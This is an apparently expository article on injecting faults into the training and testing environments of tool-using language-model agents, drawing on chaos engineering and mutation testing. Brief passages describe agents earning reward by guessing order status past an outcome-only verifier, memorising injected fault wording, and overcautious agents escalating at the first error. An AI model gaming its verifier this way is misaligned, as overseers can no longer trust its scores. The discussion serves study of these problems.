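# Fault injection and perturbation in the training of language-model agents

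## How agents are trained and why their environments are broken on purpose

A language-model agent is a language model that acts over several steps by calling tools, such as a database search or a payment function, and reading what they return. Developers train agents in an environment made up of tools, data, simulated users and a scoring program. In most training environments every tool works every time, whereas in deployment tools time out, return old data and change their interfaces. Some developers therefore break their training environments on purpose. They inject faults, which are departures from the environment's normal behaviour, or other perturbations, such as altered interfaces and added noise. The idea has precedents in chaos engineering, the practice of deliberately causing failures in running software, and in robotics, where researchers train robots in randomly varied simulators.

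### One refund, from task to update

A customer asks an online shop's customer-service agent for a refund on a water bottle. The agent has to look up the order, check the shop's refund rule (only delivered orders qualify, and each order qualifies once) and issue the refund. This example follows *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), which includes a test shop with 500 users, 1,000 orders and 15 tools, 7 of which can change the database. A language model plays the customer from a script that the agent never sees.

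Reinforcement learning trains an agent in such a simulated shop by repeating four steps. First, the trainer picks a task, which sets the starting database and the customer's script. The agent then makes one complete attempt at the task, called a rollout. It looks up the order, writes to the customer, calls the refund tool and continues until the simulated customer ends the conversation. Next, a scoring program called a verifier compares the final database with the one a correct refund would have produced. In τ-bench, the reward is 1 if the two are identical and the agent's messages contain all the information the customer asked for, and 0 otherwise. Finally, an optimiser adjusts the model's weights to make the actions in high-scoring rollouts more likely.

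*Not Every User Says It All* (2026) describes training of this kind on 80 retail tasks from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, with the database check as the reward. For a larger run, Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Bench2Robust*, scheduled three passes over 937 retail tasks with 16 rollouts per task, or about 45,000 rollouts in total. Training often starts with imitation. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, fine-tuned their models on 1,198 successful travel-planning rollouts from a stronger model before reinforcement learning.

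The verifier in the refund example scores only the outcome, not the steps the agent took to reach it. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent can earn full reward for a return that the customer never confirmed. Faults make this problem worse, because an agent whose lookup fails can guess that the order has arrived and still score 1 if the guess is right.

The update step has to separate good rollouts from easy tasks. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that DeepSeek researchers introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), does so by comparison. The agent attempts the same task several times, and each rollout i receives an advantage

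Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

where rᵢ is the rollout's reward, μ is the mean reward of the group and σ is the group's standard deviation. Suppose the agent attempts the refund eight times and succeeds twice. Then μ = 0.25 and σ = √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each success gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 ≈ +1.73 and each failure gets −0.25 / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. Every token that the model wrote in a rollout carries that rollout's advantage, so the optimiser makes the text of the two successes more likely and the text of the six failures less likely.

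If all eight rollouts in a group fail, or all eight succeed, there is nothing to compare and the model learns nothing from the group. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) gives the probability of such a group as p^G + (1 − p)^G, where p is the success rate and G is the group size. With p = 0.5 and G = 8 this is under 1%, but if faults push the success rate down to 5%, it rises to about two thirds. This is the first drawback of breaking the environment. It probably explains part of why learning slowed when Wu and colleagues made 10% of tool calls fail during training, and why the trained model did worse even on a test without faults.

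Faults also add luck to the comparison between rollouts. Suppose the agent handles the refund equally well in all eight rollouts, but a fault ruins four of them. The four successful rollouts get an advantage of +1 and the ruined ones get −1, so the update reinforces whatever the agent happened to do differently in the rollouts that succeeded.

### Where a fault enters

Researchers describe the agent's situation as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model of acting without full information. Five of its parts matter here.

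- The state sₜ is everything that is true at step t: the orders database, what the customer wants and whether each service is running. The agent never reads it directly.
- The action aₜ is a tool call or a message to the customer.
- The transition T(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) gives the probability of each next state. A successful refund call changes the order's status to "return requested".
- The observation oₜ is what the agent reads: the customer's words, the list of available tools and the text that tools return.
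- The reward R is the verifier's score.

The agent is a policy π_θ(aₜ | hₜ), a rule with weights θ that assigns a probability to each action aₜ given the history hₜ of everything the agent has read and done so far. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) explains that in τ-bench's unperturbed retail environment, database calls are deterministic and only the simulated customer's replies are random. Perturbations add randomness to other parts of the environment.

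| Perturbation | Part it changes | In the refund task |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | Transition | The refund call does not run, the database stays as it was, and the agent reads an error message |
| Stale value | Observation | The lookup runs, but the agent reads "pending" for an order that has arrived |
| Renamed tool | Actions, and the tool list in the observation | The refund tool has a new name, and a call to the old name fails |
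| Distractor tool | Actions, and the tool list in the observation | A second tool looks like the refund tool and is the wrong choice |

The treatment of timeouts and stale values follows Chen, Nguyen and colleagues. A timeout is an explicit fault, and the agent knows from the error message that something went wrong. A stale value is a silent fault because the output looks valid but is wrong. If the order status is a stale "pending", the refund rule requires the agent to refuse a customer who is owed money. The agent cannot tell from that result alone whether the order is really pending, so it can find the error only by checking another source, such as a second lookup or the customer.

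There are also training examples for the two interface changes. In *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026), a second model rewrites tool names and documentation with synonyms, so that the agent in training has to rely on what a tool does rather than on a memorised name. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) includes distractor tools and sorts its 22 perturbations into four groups by the part of the decision process they affect. The label of the "reward" group can mislead, because the group contains deceptive tool names and false notes about cost or speed, which in the notation above are changes to what the agent reads.

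Chen, Nguyen and colleagues do not change the reward, and their method depends on this. When the tool fails, the customer is still owed the same refund, so the verifier checks for the same final database, and any change in score comes from how the agent handled the failure.

They acknowledge that timeouts in their environment are safer than real ones. A simulated call that times out has never run, so a retry is always safe. A real payment service can issue a refund even if the confirmation never reaches the agent. An agent that has learned in training to retry after every timeout would then pay the customer twice.

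### What a clean environment leaves out

τ-bench's tools do return errors, "payment not found" for example, but these follow from the agent's own mistakes. An agent that trains only in such a shop has every reason to treat an error as a sign that its call was wrong. After a timeout the better response is usually to make the same call again.

Data from Zhou and colleagues fit this account. They replaced the result of the first tool call with a temporary error and gave each model one more turn. A three-billion-parameter model, trained by reinforcement learning on clean examples, failed 808 of these trials. In 53% of the failures it made a wrong call, typically to the same tool with slightly altered arguments. In the other 47% it made no call and often told the user that the tool seemed to have failed. The tasks were single-turn, so the model had no later chance to correct itself.

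Faults that are rare on any single call are not rare over a long task, so it matters how an agent handles them. If each call fails independently with probability f, a task with n calls has no faults with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. Ten calls is a realistic length, since the successful rollouts that Wu and colleagues used for imitation average 9.2. The table below compares these probabilities with pass rates that Chen, Nguyen and colleagues measured at the same fault rates. Their model has four billion parameters, was not trained on faults, and passes about 64% of the same retail tasks when every tool works.

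| Calls with a fault | Ten-call tasks with no fault | Measured pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 53.2% |
| 10% | 35% | 49.0% |
| 20% | 11% | 35.3% |
| 40% | 0.6% | 21.6% |

The retail tasks vary in length, so the two columns are only roughly comparable. Still, if every fault made the task fail, a 5% fault rate would cut the pass rate to about 38% and a 40% rate would cut it to almost zero. The model does much better than that, so it already has some capacity for recovery, which means completing the task after a fault by retrying, switching to another route or correcting the call. The robustness gap, the success rate without perturbations minus the success rate with them, measures the capacity it still lacks and is about 11 points at the lowest fault rate and 43 at the highest. Larger models show the gap too. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues ran seven models on ten sets of tasks at the 40%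 setting, and the success rate fell in 69 of the 70 combinations.

It is harder to say which row of the table most resembles the real world. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues call their 40% setting a stress test, not an estimate of real failure rates. *Agent-Reflex* (2026) measured an error rate by running agents on nine public benchmarks. Of the 177,700 tool results logged, 24,510 (13.8%) were errors. At that rate, only 23% of ten-call tasks would run without an error. The agents presumably caused some of these errors themselves, so the figure overstates how unreliable the tools were. It also leaves out silent faults, which produce no error message.

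The other weak assumption is that calls fail independently. A service that is down for a minute fails every call in that minute. At the same average failure rate, clustered failures affect fewer tasks but hit each one repeatedly, so a plain retry does not help.

### Training on many environments instead of one

Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act under Noise*, attribute much of the drop in deployment to a mismatch: agents learn with clear instructions and stable tools, then meet neither. The proposed cure changes the objective of training. Let ξ stand for the settings of an environment, such as the tool names, the fault probabilities and the services that are down. Let J(θ, ξ) be the expected reward of an agent with weights θ in that environment. Ordinary training uses a single clean environment ξ₀ and looks for

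max over θ of J(θ, ξ₀).

Training on perturbations looks for

max over θ of E[J(θ, ξ)], with ξ drawn at random from a distribution p(ξ).

The second formula defines domain randomization, which means training across randomly varied simulators so that the real world falls within the range of variation. Muratore, Ramos and colleagues (2021) state the definition in this form in *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) trained an object detector on images with random textures, lighting and camera positions, hoping that the real world would look to the model like "just another variation". For tool-using agents, the varied simulator is the shop with its tools.

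The formula takes an average, so the designer's choice of p(ξ) determines how much a fault matters. Suppose one agent completes 70% of refunds when the tools work and 30% when they fail, while a second completes 64% and 40%. If half of the training environments contain faults, the second agent has the higher average, 52% against 50%. If only a tenth do, the first has the higher average, 66% against 61.6%. Training on this objective can therefore sacrifice clean performance for robustness, or the reverse, depending on p(ξ). An agent can also have a good average and still fail every time one rare fault occurs.

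According to *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a study of vehicle control, a wider distribution of training conditions covers larger differences between simulator and machine, but it makes learning harder and can make the resulting policy overcautious. An overcautious refund agent would look up every order three times, or hand the customer to a human at the first error.

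### Training, testing and ordinary code

Training on faults changes the model's weights, while testing with faults measures the robustness gap without changing them. The same program can inject the faults in both cases, as in *Bench2Robust*, so it is easy to mistake a good test for a training method or to test an agent on the same faults it trained on. For that reason, some researchers use held-out faults, which are kinds of fault that appear only in the test.

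Programmers were using ordinary code, with no learning involved, to handle unreliable services long before language models. The Amazon Builders' Library's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* names timeouts, retries and backoff (waiting longer between attempts) as the basic tools. Client software from the cloud provider AWS automatically retries calls after dropped connections, read timeouts and other errors that are likely to pass. If such code surrounds the refund agent, many faults never reach the model, and training the model on them would be wasted effort.

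Retry code cannot handle every failure in the refund example. It does not catch a stale "pending", because a stale value raises no error. It also cannot safely repeat every call. AWS's *REL05-BP03 Control and limit retry calls* lists duplicated results among the dangers of retrying operations that are not idempotent, meaning that doing them twice has a different effect from doing them once. A refund is not idempotent unless the payment service recognises the repeated request. A person or an agent has to check the order again and decide whether the first attempt went through, and that judgement is a better target for training than simply retrying.

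Instructions in the prompt can rival training on injected faults. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues gave their model a block of text listing substitute tools, rules for retrying and past recovery rates. On 402 retail tasks held out from training, with faults at the 40% setting, the block raised the pass rate from 20.1% to 36.9% with no change to the weights. Reinforcement learning on injected faults, tested without the block, reached 26.4%, and the two together reached 40.8%.

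## What software engineering learned from injecting faults

Retry code runs only when something goes wrong, so a mistake in it can stay hidden until an outage. Engineers have long injected faults into software to find such mistakes early. Agent developers can borrow the vocabulary and experimental methods of this work, and learn from its measurements of how closely injected faults resemble real ones.

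### Fault, error and failure

Dependability research studies when people can justifiably rely on a computer system. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, defines a failure as an event in which a system's service deviates from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the known or supposed cause of an error. A fault is dormant until it causes an error, and many errors never cause a failure.

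Suppose a programmer at the online shop forgot to write the line of code that updates an order's stored status when the parcel arrives. The missing line is a fault. Once a parcel arrives, the outdated "pending" status is an error, and when the lookup tool returns it, the tool has failed. This failure is a fault for the refund agent. It puts a wrong order status into the agent's history, which is an error, and the agent may then wrongly refuse a refund, which is a failure. In *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems*, Laprie describes this chain, in which one component's failure causes a fault in the next.

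Anyone who injects faults also needs a fault model, a formal description of the faults that engineers expect a system to meet in operation. Natella (2011), in *Achieving Representative Faultloads in Software Fault Injection*, shows why the model matters with the standard measure of fault tolerance, called coverage:

c = Σ h(f, a) · p(f, a)

Here f is a fault, a is a sequence of inputs, h is 1 if the system handles that combination correctly and 0 if not, and p is the combination's relative probability. Suppose an agent handles 90% of timeouts and 20% of stale values. If timeouts make up nine tenths of faults and stale values the rest, its coverage is 83%. If timeouts make up only half, the same agent's coverage is 55%. An accurate coverage figure therefore requires accurate probabilities in the fault model.

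### Injecting faults into programs

In the classic set-up that Natella describes, one program feeds inputs to the system under test, a second introduces a fault and a third records what happens. Testers usually inject only one or a few faults per run. They then compare the result with a "golden run", which has no injected fault.

Early experimenters damaged hardware physically, with radiation or disturbances to the power supply. Later tools imitated hardware faults in software, for example by flipping single bits in memory, and Natella notes that engineers generally accept these imitations as realistic. Programming mistakes are harder to imitate. In *On the Emulation of Software Faults by Software Fault Injection*, Madeira, Costa and Vieira (2000) found that one such tool could not reproduce about 44% of the real bugs they examined. Newer tools change the program's code instead. One of them,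 G-SWFIT, makes 13 types of change modelled on the most frequent bugs in widely used software.

A faster method is to inject the errors a bug would cause instead of the bug itself. In *An Experimental Comparison of Fault and Error Injection*, Christmansson, Hiller and Rimén (1998) injected 1,600 software faults and 5,400 errors into an embedded system. Preparing the faults took about 120 times as long as preparing the errors. However, Lanzaro, Natella and colleagues found that errors injected at a component's interface poorly imitate the effects of software faults.

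Most fault injection for agents uses this easier method. An injection layer, a program between the agent and its tools, alters what a tool returns without breaking the tool. Simulating a timeout this way probably loses little realism, because most timeouts look alike to the caller. Realism is harder to achieve for silent faults, because they often come from bugs in a tool or its data and can take forms that nobody thought to put in the injection layer.

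### Chaos engineering at Netflix

Classic fault injection takes place in a test laboratory, but the video-streaming company Netflix moved it to the servers its customers were using. Its program Chaos Monkey picks virtual machines at random and shuts them down, but only during working hours, when engineers can respond quickly. *Chaos Engineering* (Basiri, Behnam and colleagues, 2017) reports that all engineers at Netflix came to design services that survive the loss of a machine. The company then began to make requests between services fail, and to rehearse the loss of an entire Amazon cloud region by redirecting its traffic.

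Basiri and colleagues call this practice chaos engineering and describe it as a kind of controlled experiment. Engineers first choose a measurable output that shows whether the system is behaving normally, or in its "steady state". Netflix uses the number of viewers who start a video each second, which follows a predictable daily curve. Processor load would be a worse choice, because it can rise without any viewer noticing.

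The engineers then state a hypothesis about the steady state and try to disprove it. In an example from Basiri and colleagues, they test a bookmark service, which stores where each viewer stopped watching. The engineers select a small percentage of users and split them into two groups. Every request to the bookmark service fails for one group, while the control group gets normal service. They hypothesize that both groups will start videos at about the same rate, because the player can begin a film from the start. If the rates differ, the engineers have found a weakness. The measure is coarse, since a viewer who loses their place but presses play still counts as a success.

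Netflix experiments on live traffic because it cannot rebuild its whole system in a laboratory and because simulated customers do not behave quite like real ones. Basiri and colleagues describe a failure that testing each component alone would not reveal. A service returns a temporary error, a cache mistakenly stores it, and other customers who make the same request then receive the error from the cache.

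Experiments on real customers need limits. Netflix's engineers can restrict a fault to some users, and they may stop an experiment early if internal measurements look wrong, even when viewers have noticed nothing. *Principles of Chaos Engineering*, a statement of the method last updated in 2019, makes this a rule, "Minimize Blast Radius". O'Reilly's *Minimize Blast Radius* recalls that the Chernobyl disaster began as a test of backup power for the reactor's coolant pumps. Live experiments get less attention than their place in the theory suggests. *Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!* (2025), a review of writing on chaos engineering, found that fewer sources discuss them than discuss steady states and hypotheses.

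### Searching for damaging combinations

Chaos Monkey picks its targets at random, which is a poor way to find failures that need several faults at once. A system of 100 services has 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets of failed services. Even if a failure needs only two particular services to be down, that pair is one of 4,950. Experts can guess which combinations are dangerous, but then every service needs an expert who has time to do this.

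Lineage-driven fault injection, which Peter Alvaro and two co-authors introduced in 2015, starts from a successful outcome and works backwards to identify which services contributed to it and what other routes could have produced it. Faults can prevent the outcome only if they block every route. In *Automating Failure Testing Research at Internet Scale*, Alvaro, Andrus and colleagues (2016) describe how they adapted the method to Netflix.

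One of their cases is the request that loads the first list of films when a viewer opens the app. In a normal run the list came from a cache, so the program generated the hypothesis that losing the cache would break the request. The program disabled the cache for a few requests, but the app still opened because another service rebuilt the list using several others.

The reasoning is easier to follow in a simplified version with a cache C, a list-building service B and one service G that B depends on. Let F stand for "fails". After the first run, the program knows only one route, and its condition for failure is

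F(C).

After the experiment it knows two routes, and the condition becomes

F(C) and (F(B) or F(G)).

The smallest combinations that satisfy this condition are {C, B} and {C, G}, so these are the next two experiments. The program never disables the cache alone again. Each experiment either finds a bug or reveals another route that rules out some of the remaining combinations.

Alvaro and colleagues covered this request with just under 200 experiments and found 11 critical failures, several of which needed a combination of faults. They compare this with the 2¹⁰⁰ experiments an exhaustive search would need, but nobody would run such a search, and the comparison does not show how many of the 11 failures random injection would have found with the same effort. The original prototype provides better evidence, because it found bugs in communication protocols and other systems with orders of magnitude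 fewer runs than random injection.

The method should be easier to use on agents in one respect, because a simulated shop can restore the same database and run the same task again. Netflix could not replay a customer's request, so Alvaro and colleagues had to treat similar requests from different customers as repeats. But an agent chooses its own route, and training changes those choices, so a map of the routes would soon be out of date. This is also a problem for algorithms that choose faults during training.

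### Whether injected faults resemble real ones

Natella tested the realism of G-SWFIT's faults on two database systems, MySQL and PostgreSQL, and on RTEMS, an operating system for embedded devices. Natella injected 76,416 faults, one at a time, and ran each faulty version against 50 of the developers' own tests, for a total of about 3.8 million runs. The bugs that matter in operation are those that testing missed, so Natella classed a fault as unrepresentative if at least half of the tests caught it.

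| System | Faults injected | Code covered by the full test suite | Unrepresentative faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| MySQL | 39,539 | 76% | 14.57% |
| PostgreSQL | 32,915 | 66% | 23.13% |
| RTEMS | 3,962 | 96% | 72.23% |

The cut-off at half of the tests hardly affects these figures, because most faults were caught either by fewer than 20% of the tests or by more than 90%. RTEMS has by far the most thorough tests, which leave few places where a realistic bug could go undetected. A fault's location in the code affected whether it was representative, but its type made no statistically significant difference. A filter that chose locations by measures of code complexity raised the share of representative faults and removed up to 69% of the faults.

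All of G-SWFIT's fault types came from real bugs, so the result about types does not suggest that any type would work. The result about locations is a useful warning for agent developers. Spreading timeouts evenly across a shop's tools may be unrealistic, even if each timeout looks realistic, because some services fail more often than others.

Natella's criterion is also indirect, because it measures whether a fault is hard to detect, not whether it looks like a bug that a programmer actually made. A change with no effect on the program would pass every test and count as representative. To check the criterion, Natella took about 9,200 MySQL faults that at most three tests had caught and ran a demanding database workload for 30 minutes with each fault present. Only 2.44% caused a failure. This confirms that the faults are hard to find, but some of them may be harmless.

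*Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) compared mutants with real bugs. A mutant is a copy of a program with one small artificial change, such as a plus sign turned into a minus. Developers assume that the more mutants a set of tests detects, the better the set is. The researchers collected 357 bugs that developers had fixed in five Java programs and generated 230,000 mutants of the same programs. For each bug, they built pairs of test sets that differed only by a test that exposed the bug. If mutants are good substitutes for real bugs, the set with the extra test should also detect more mutants.

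For 73% of the bugs, adding a test that exposed the bug also increased the number of mutants detected. Part of this effect came from running more of the program. The number of detected mutants rose in 94% of the pairs when the extra test reached new code, compared with 59% when it did not. Of the 95 bugs with no matching mutant, 32 would need better or additional rules for making mutants. Just and colleagues saw no suitable rule for the other 63, or 17% of all the bugs. Most of these were wrong algorithms, which a small change to correct code would not imitate.

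Just and colleagues also examined 35,141 automatically generated test sets and found that sets that detected more mutants tended to detect more real bugs. Artificial faults can thus be good enough to rank test sets even when many of the faults are unrealistic. Using them to estimate how often a system will fail is riskier, because the estimate depends on the mix of faults. Hand-written faults aren't necessarily realistic either. Andrews (2005) found that they seemed harder to detect than real faults, which mutants did resemble.

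### Repairing a system and training one

When a chaos experiment exposes a weakness, engineers look for the cause and repair it. The Register's *Netflix picks up Molly at university, scores harsh character assessment* (2016) reports that Netflix used the lineage-driven prototype to find five problems, which it then fixed. In agent training, an optimiser rather than an engineer changes the agent, guided only by the reward the agent earns under the injected faults.

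An agent can therefore learn the patterns of the injected faults instead of how to handle real ones. Suppose every injected timeout has the same wording and disappears on the second call. The agent can earn full reward by repeating any call that returns those exact words, and the reward does not favour a more general rule. An engineer fixing the same weakness would know that real services word their errors differently and sometimes stay down for an hour.

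The contrast has limits, because Chaos Monkey also worked partly by leading engineers who expected it to design their new services differently. The work on mutants offers a closer parallel to training. Just and colleagues warn that if developers use mutants to decide which tests to keep, the remaining tests may catch fewer real bugs even though they detect just as many mutants. Training on injected faults carries the same risk, and measuring it requires testing on held-out faults.

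Several experimental practices carry over well to training agents. The most important is the fault-free control, in which the same agent attempts the same task from the same starting database with every tool working. Because agents vary from one attempt to the next, a single fault-free run is not enough. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues measured pass rates of 64% without faults and 53% at the 5% fault rate. With 16 independent attempts under each condition, the standard error of the difference would be about 17 points, larger than the 11-point gap. The gap would be twice its standard error only with about 160 attempts under each condition. The control also needs repeating during training, because each update changes the agent. Basiri and colleagues automate their experiments for a similar reason, since every change to Netflix's software makes old results less trustworthy.

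Changing one thing at a time is just as useful for diagnosis. If the lookup times out and the refund tool is renamed in the same rollout, a failed refund does not show which change the agent mishandled. Training can still combine faults, since some weaknesses appear only when faults occur together.

Giuffrida, Kuijsten and Tanenbaum (2013) point out that random fault injection makes experiments hard to reproduce or compare. Recording the seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices, helps, but it may not be enough for agents. If the seed makes the third call fail, one agent may lose its order lookup and another its refund call. Tying each fault to a particular tool and request makes the comparison fairer.

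Experimenting on live traffic does not carry over to a simulated shop. The shop has no real customers, so developers can break every tool at once without harming anyone. But they also lose the unexpected interactions that led Netflix to experiment on its live system. For example, a cache can keep serving a temporary error after the original fault has passed, but this will happen in the simulated shop only if the simulation includes such a cache or someone has added that fault to the injector.

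## Which faults are injected and how the lists are made

An injector can produce only the faults on its list, so the list limits what an agent can learn from a training environment. Researchers have made these lists by counting errors in logs, searching bug reports and sorting the noise in conversations between users and agents, and the lists differ a good deal.

### Where a fault enters, whether it shows and how long it lasts

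Three properties of a fault largely determine how an agent should respond. One is where the fault enters, which can be the tools, their results, the customer's message or the shop's written rules.

Faults can also be explicit or silent. *AgentCheck* (2026), which describes a workbench for testing agents, lists four silent faults in data: an outdated value, conflicting results from two tools, an answer to a different question, and an empty result with no error.

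Faults also differ in persistence. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds: permanent faults recur on every call until someone fixes them, transient faults clear on their own, and intermittent faults come and go in bursts. The fault list in *ReliabilityBench* (2026) records whether a retry can succeed, which can differ even between similar errors. A retry can succeed after an ordinary rate limit, but not after one caused by a suspended account.

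| Fault in the refund task | Where it enters | Explicit or silent | Persistence | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The refund call times out once | Tool execution | Explicit | Transient | Check the order, then retry |
| The agent's login has expired | Tool execution | Explicit | Permanent | Ask for new credentials |
| The lookup sometimes returns an old status | Tool result | Silent | Intermittent | Check another source |
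| The refund tool's description is wrong | Tool list | Silent | Permanent | Compare it with what the tool does |
| The customer gives the wrong order number | User message | Silent | Until the agent asks | Ask the customer |

### Counting errors in logs

The list in *Agent-Reflex* comes from the 24,510 errors logged in its benchmark runs. A language model sorted the errors into eight families by wording. One error can belong to several families, so the shares below are out of all matches.

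| Family | Share | Recommended response |
|---|---|---|
| Server or gateway unavailable | 33.6% | Wait and retry, then switch to another server |
| Authentication or permission | 17.9% | Renew the credentials or ask for access |
| Timeout | 14.7% | Check whether anything changed, then retry |
| Missing resource | 10.5% | Check the identifier or search for the record |
| Invalid argument | 10.2% | Correct the call |
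| Unspecified execution error | 8.3% | Read the message before choosing a response |
| Rate limit | 4.5% | Wait, or send fewer requests |
| Network connection | 0.3% | Retry unless the error keeps returning |

The agent's own mistakes probably cause most invalid-argument errors, and missing-resource errors when the agent has the wrong identifier. Together the two families make up about a fifth of the total. The drawback of injecting them is that the message can be false, as when a correct call returns "invalid argument", and an agent that sees this often may learn to ignore a useful signal.

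The training method, which teaches agents to recover from failures, injects the eight error families equally often, rather than in their measured shares, so that the agent gets enough practice with rare ones. Network errors therefore rise from 0.3% of logged errors to 12.5% of injected ones, while server outages fall from 33.6% to 12.5%. The errors that an agent can often clear by waiting and retrying (server outages, timeouts, rate limits and network errors) change much less as a group, from 53% to 50%.

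### Starting from bug reports

Zhou and colleagues wanted evidence that each of the 22 perturbations in AgentRobustBench happens in real software, so they tied each one to a GitHub bug report or a published study. Eighteen have a report that matches directly. The other four rest on related reports or on research about how the wording of tool descriptions affects a model's choices. When the researchers rechecked their evidence, they replaced two reports that described a different problem.

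A bug report shows that a fault has happened, but not how often. The injected version can also be milder than the original. The report behind the timeout perturbation describes agents that hang forever because a widely used program sets no time limit by default, but in the benchmark the model promptly receives a message that the tool has timed out. The report behind the duplicate tool names describes a program that freezes, whereas the benchmark tests whether a model picks the right tool from two.

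With enough reports, researchers can also estimate how often each kind of fault occurs. Iannillo and colleagues collected discussions from 1,774 public projects that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. A language model classified 57,240 discussions and found 14,829 failures. Among those with a clear type and duration, 71.2% were explicit errors, 19.1% were silent faults in content, and 9.7% were delays or missing responses. In terms of duration, 91.3% were permanent, 8.0% were intermittent, and 0.75% were transient.

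These figures look very different from those in *Agent-Reflex*, where more than half of the errors belong to families that a retry can often clear. This is probably because few people file a bug report about a failure that has vanished by the time they look into it. Iannillo and colleagues acknowledge this bias and describe their mix of faults as a stress test. Silent faults are probably also under-reported, because somebody has to notice them first. Neither source measures how often tools fail in production.

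When Iannillo and colleagues injected faults in the proportions they had found, the average task-completion score of two open models fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. The 120-billion-parameter model lost at least as large a share of its score as the 20-billion-parameter model. Permanent faults can make a task impossible, so they may account for part of the drop.

### How 21 models handled one list

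Zhou and colleagues applied their 22 perturbations to 199 tasks from five existing benchmarks, producing 3,522 perturbed tasks. They tested 21 models, most with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The only closed model was OpenAI's o4-mini, so the results do not cover today's strongest models.

| Perturbation | Example | Typical drop in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in what the model reads | Typing errors in the request | Under 5 points |
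| Extra tools | A second tool with the same name | 10 to 20 points |
| Runtime errors | A timeout on the first call | About 30 points |
| Misleading tool metadata | A costly tool with "Budget" in its name | About 40 points |

In a typical metadata test, the user asks for a cheap option, and the wrong tool's name suggests a low price but its description lists a higher one. Models tended to follow the name. Larger models were not reliably more robust to either of the two most damaging groups of faults. In the Qwen3 family, for example, runtime errors caused a drop of 29 points for the 8-billion-parameter model and 38 for the 32-billion-parameter one.

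The training method made more difference than model size. Two versions of a three-billion-parameter model were trained on clean data. The one trained only to imitate examples lost 58 points on runtime errors, while the one trained with reinforcement learning lost 32.

The runtime tests are narrow because each injects only one error, on the first call of a single-turn task. A correct retry earns full credit even when the error message says the login details are invalid or expired. *Agent-Reflex* recommends doing more than retrying the same call in that case. The benchmark in effect treats a permanent fault as a transient one, so a model could score well just by retrying after every error.

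### Noise from users as well as tools

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) drew the categories in *AgentNoiseBench* from logs of conversations between users and agents, looking for noise that was both common and harmful. They chose five kinds of user noise: ambiguous requests, contradictory requests, irrelevant information, changes of topic and attempts to test the agent's limits. The five kinds of tool noise are failed calls, incomplete results, wrong results, misleading content and irrelevant content.

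A language model then writes the noise for each task. The researchers tuned its instructions so that the noise would lower the performance of OpenAI's o3 as much as possible while keeping the tasks solvable. The categories come from real use, but because of this tuning the individual examples are probably harsher than those an agent would usually encounter.

Across 24 models, accuracy fell by an average of 20.8%. Tool noise did more harm than user noise. On τ²-bench, for instance, GPT-5.2 succeeded on 81% of clean tasks, 72% of those with user noise and 61% of those with tool noise. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model can often infer what an unclear user means, but not facts that only a tool can supply. For most models, noise in the middle of a rollout did more harm than noise near the start or end.

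Failed calls were the most damaging kind of tool noise. This does not establish that explicit faults are a bigger problem than silent ones, because a success rate does not distinguish between failing to notice a fault and failing to deal with it.

### Noticing a fault and recovering from it

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) measured explicit and silent faults separately. It used 24 tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark with working simulations of file systems, travel booking, share trading and other services. Each task ran without faults and with four kinds of fault. Three were explicit: a timeout, a missing tool and an error caused by a renamed parameter. In the fourth, silent kind, the call succeeded but returned a slightly wrong result, such as a number changed by 20% to 60% or a list with an item missing.

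Kraishan tested six models, a pair from each of the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families. Each pair had one reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers, and one ordinary model. Each model attempted every task twice under every condition. Including an extra experiment on the Claude pair, there were 1,920 rollouts. Each fault occurred only once per rollout, usually early, and later calls worked normally. In 226 rollouts the fault never occurred, mostly because the agent did not call the affected tool, and Kraishan left these out.

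A separate language model judged whether the agent treated the result as a problem. It was given the call, the result and the agent's next message, but was not told whether the result contained a fault. Its verdict matched a human's in 86% of the 92 rollouts that both judged.

| Condition | Agent noticed a problem | Same final state as a fault-free run | Extra steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 26.8% | 63.3% | 0.0 |
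| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% | 0.5 |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% | 1.5 |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% | 1.9 |
| Silent wrong value | 58.8% | 60.4% | 0.6 |

Agents noticed 91.3% of explicit faults and 58.8% of silent ones. The real gap may be wider, because they also reported a problem in 26.8% of cases where the call had worked. If they reported problems at that same rate when they had missed a fault, they detected about 88% of explicit faults and 44% of silent ones.

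The recovery figures are harder to interpret because Kraishan counted a rollout as recovered if it ended in the same state as a fault-free run by the same model, but two fault-free runs agreed only 63.3% of the time. Against that baseline, only the missing tool clearly reduced recovery. The measure also excludes what the agent tells the user. An agent that reads a wrong balance and repeats it to a customer hasn't changed the database, so the rollout can still count as recovered.

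These results are compatible with those of Wang and colleagues. An agent can notice almost every failed call and still lack the information it needed, but an incomplete result may contain enough to finish the task.

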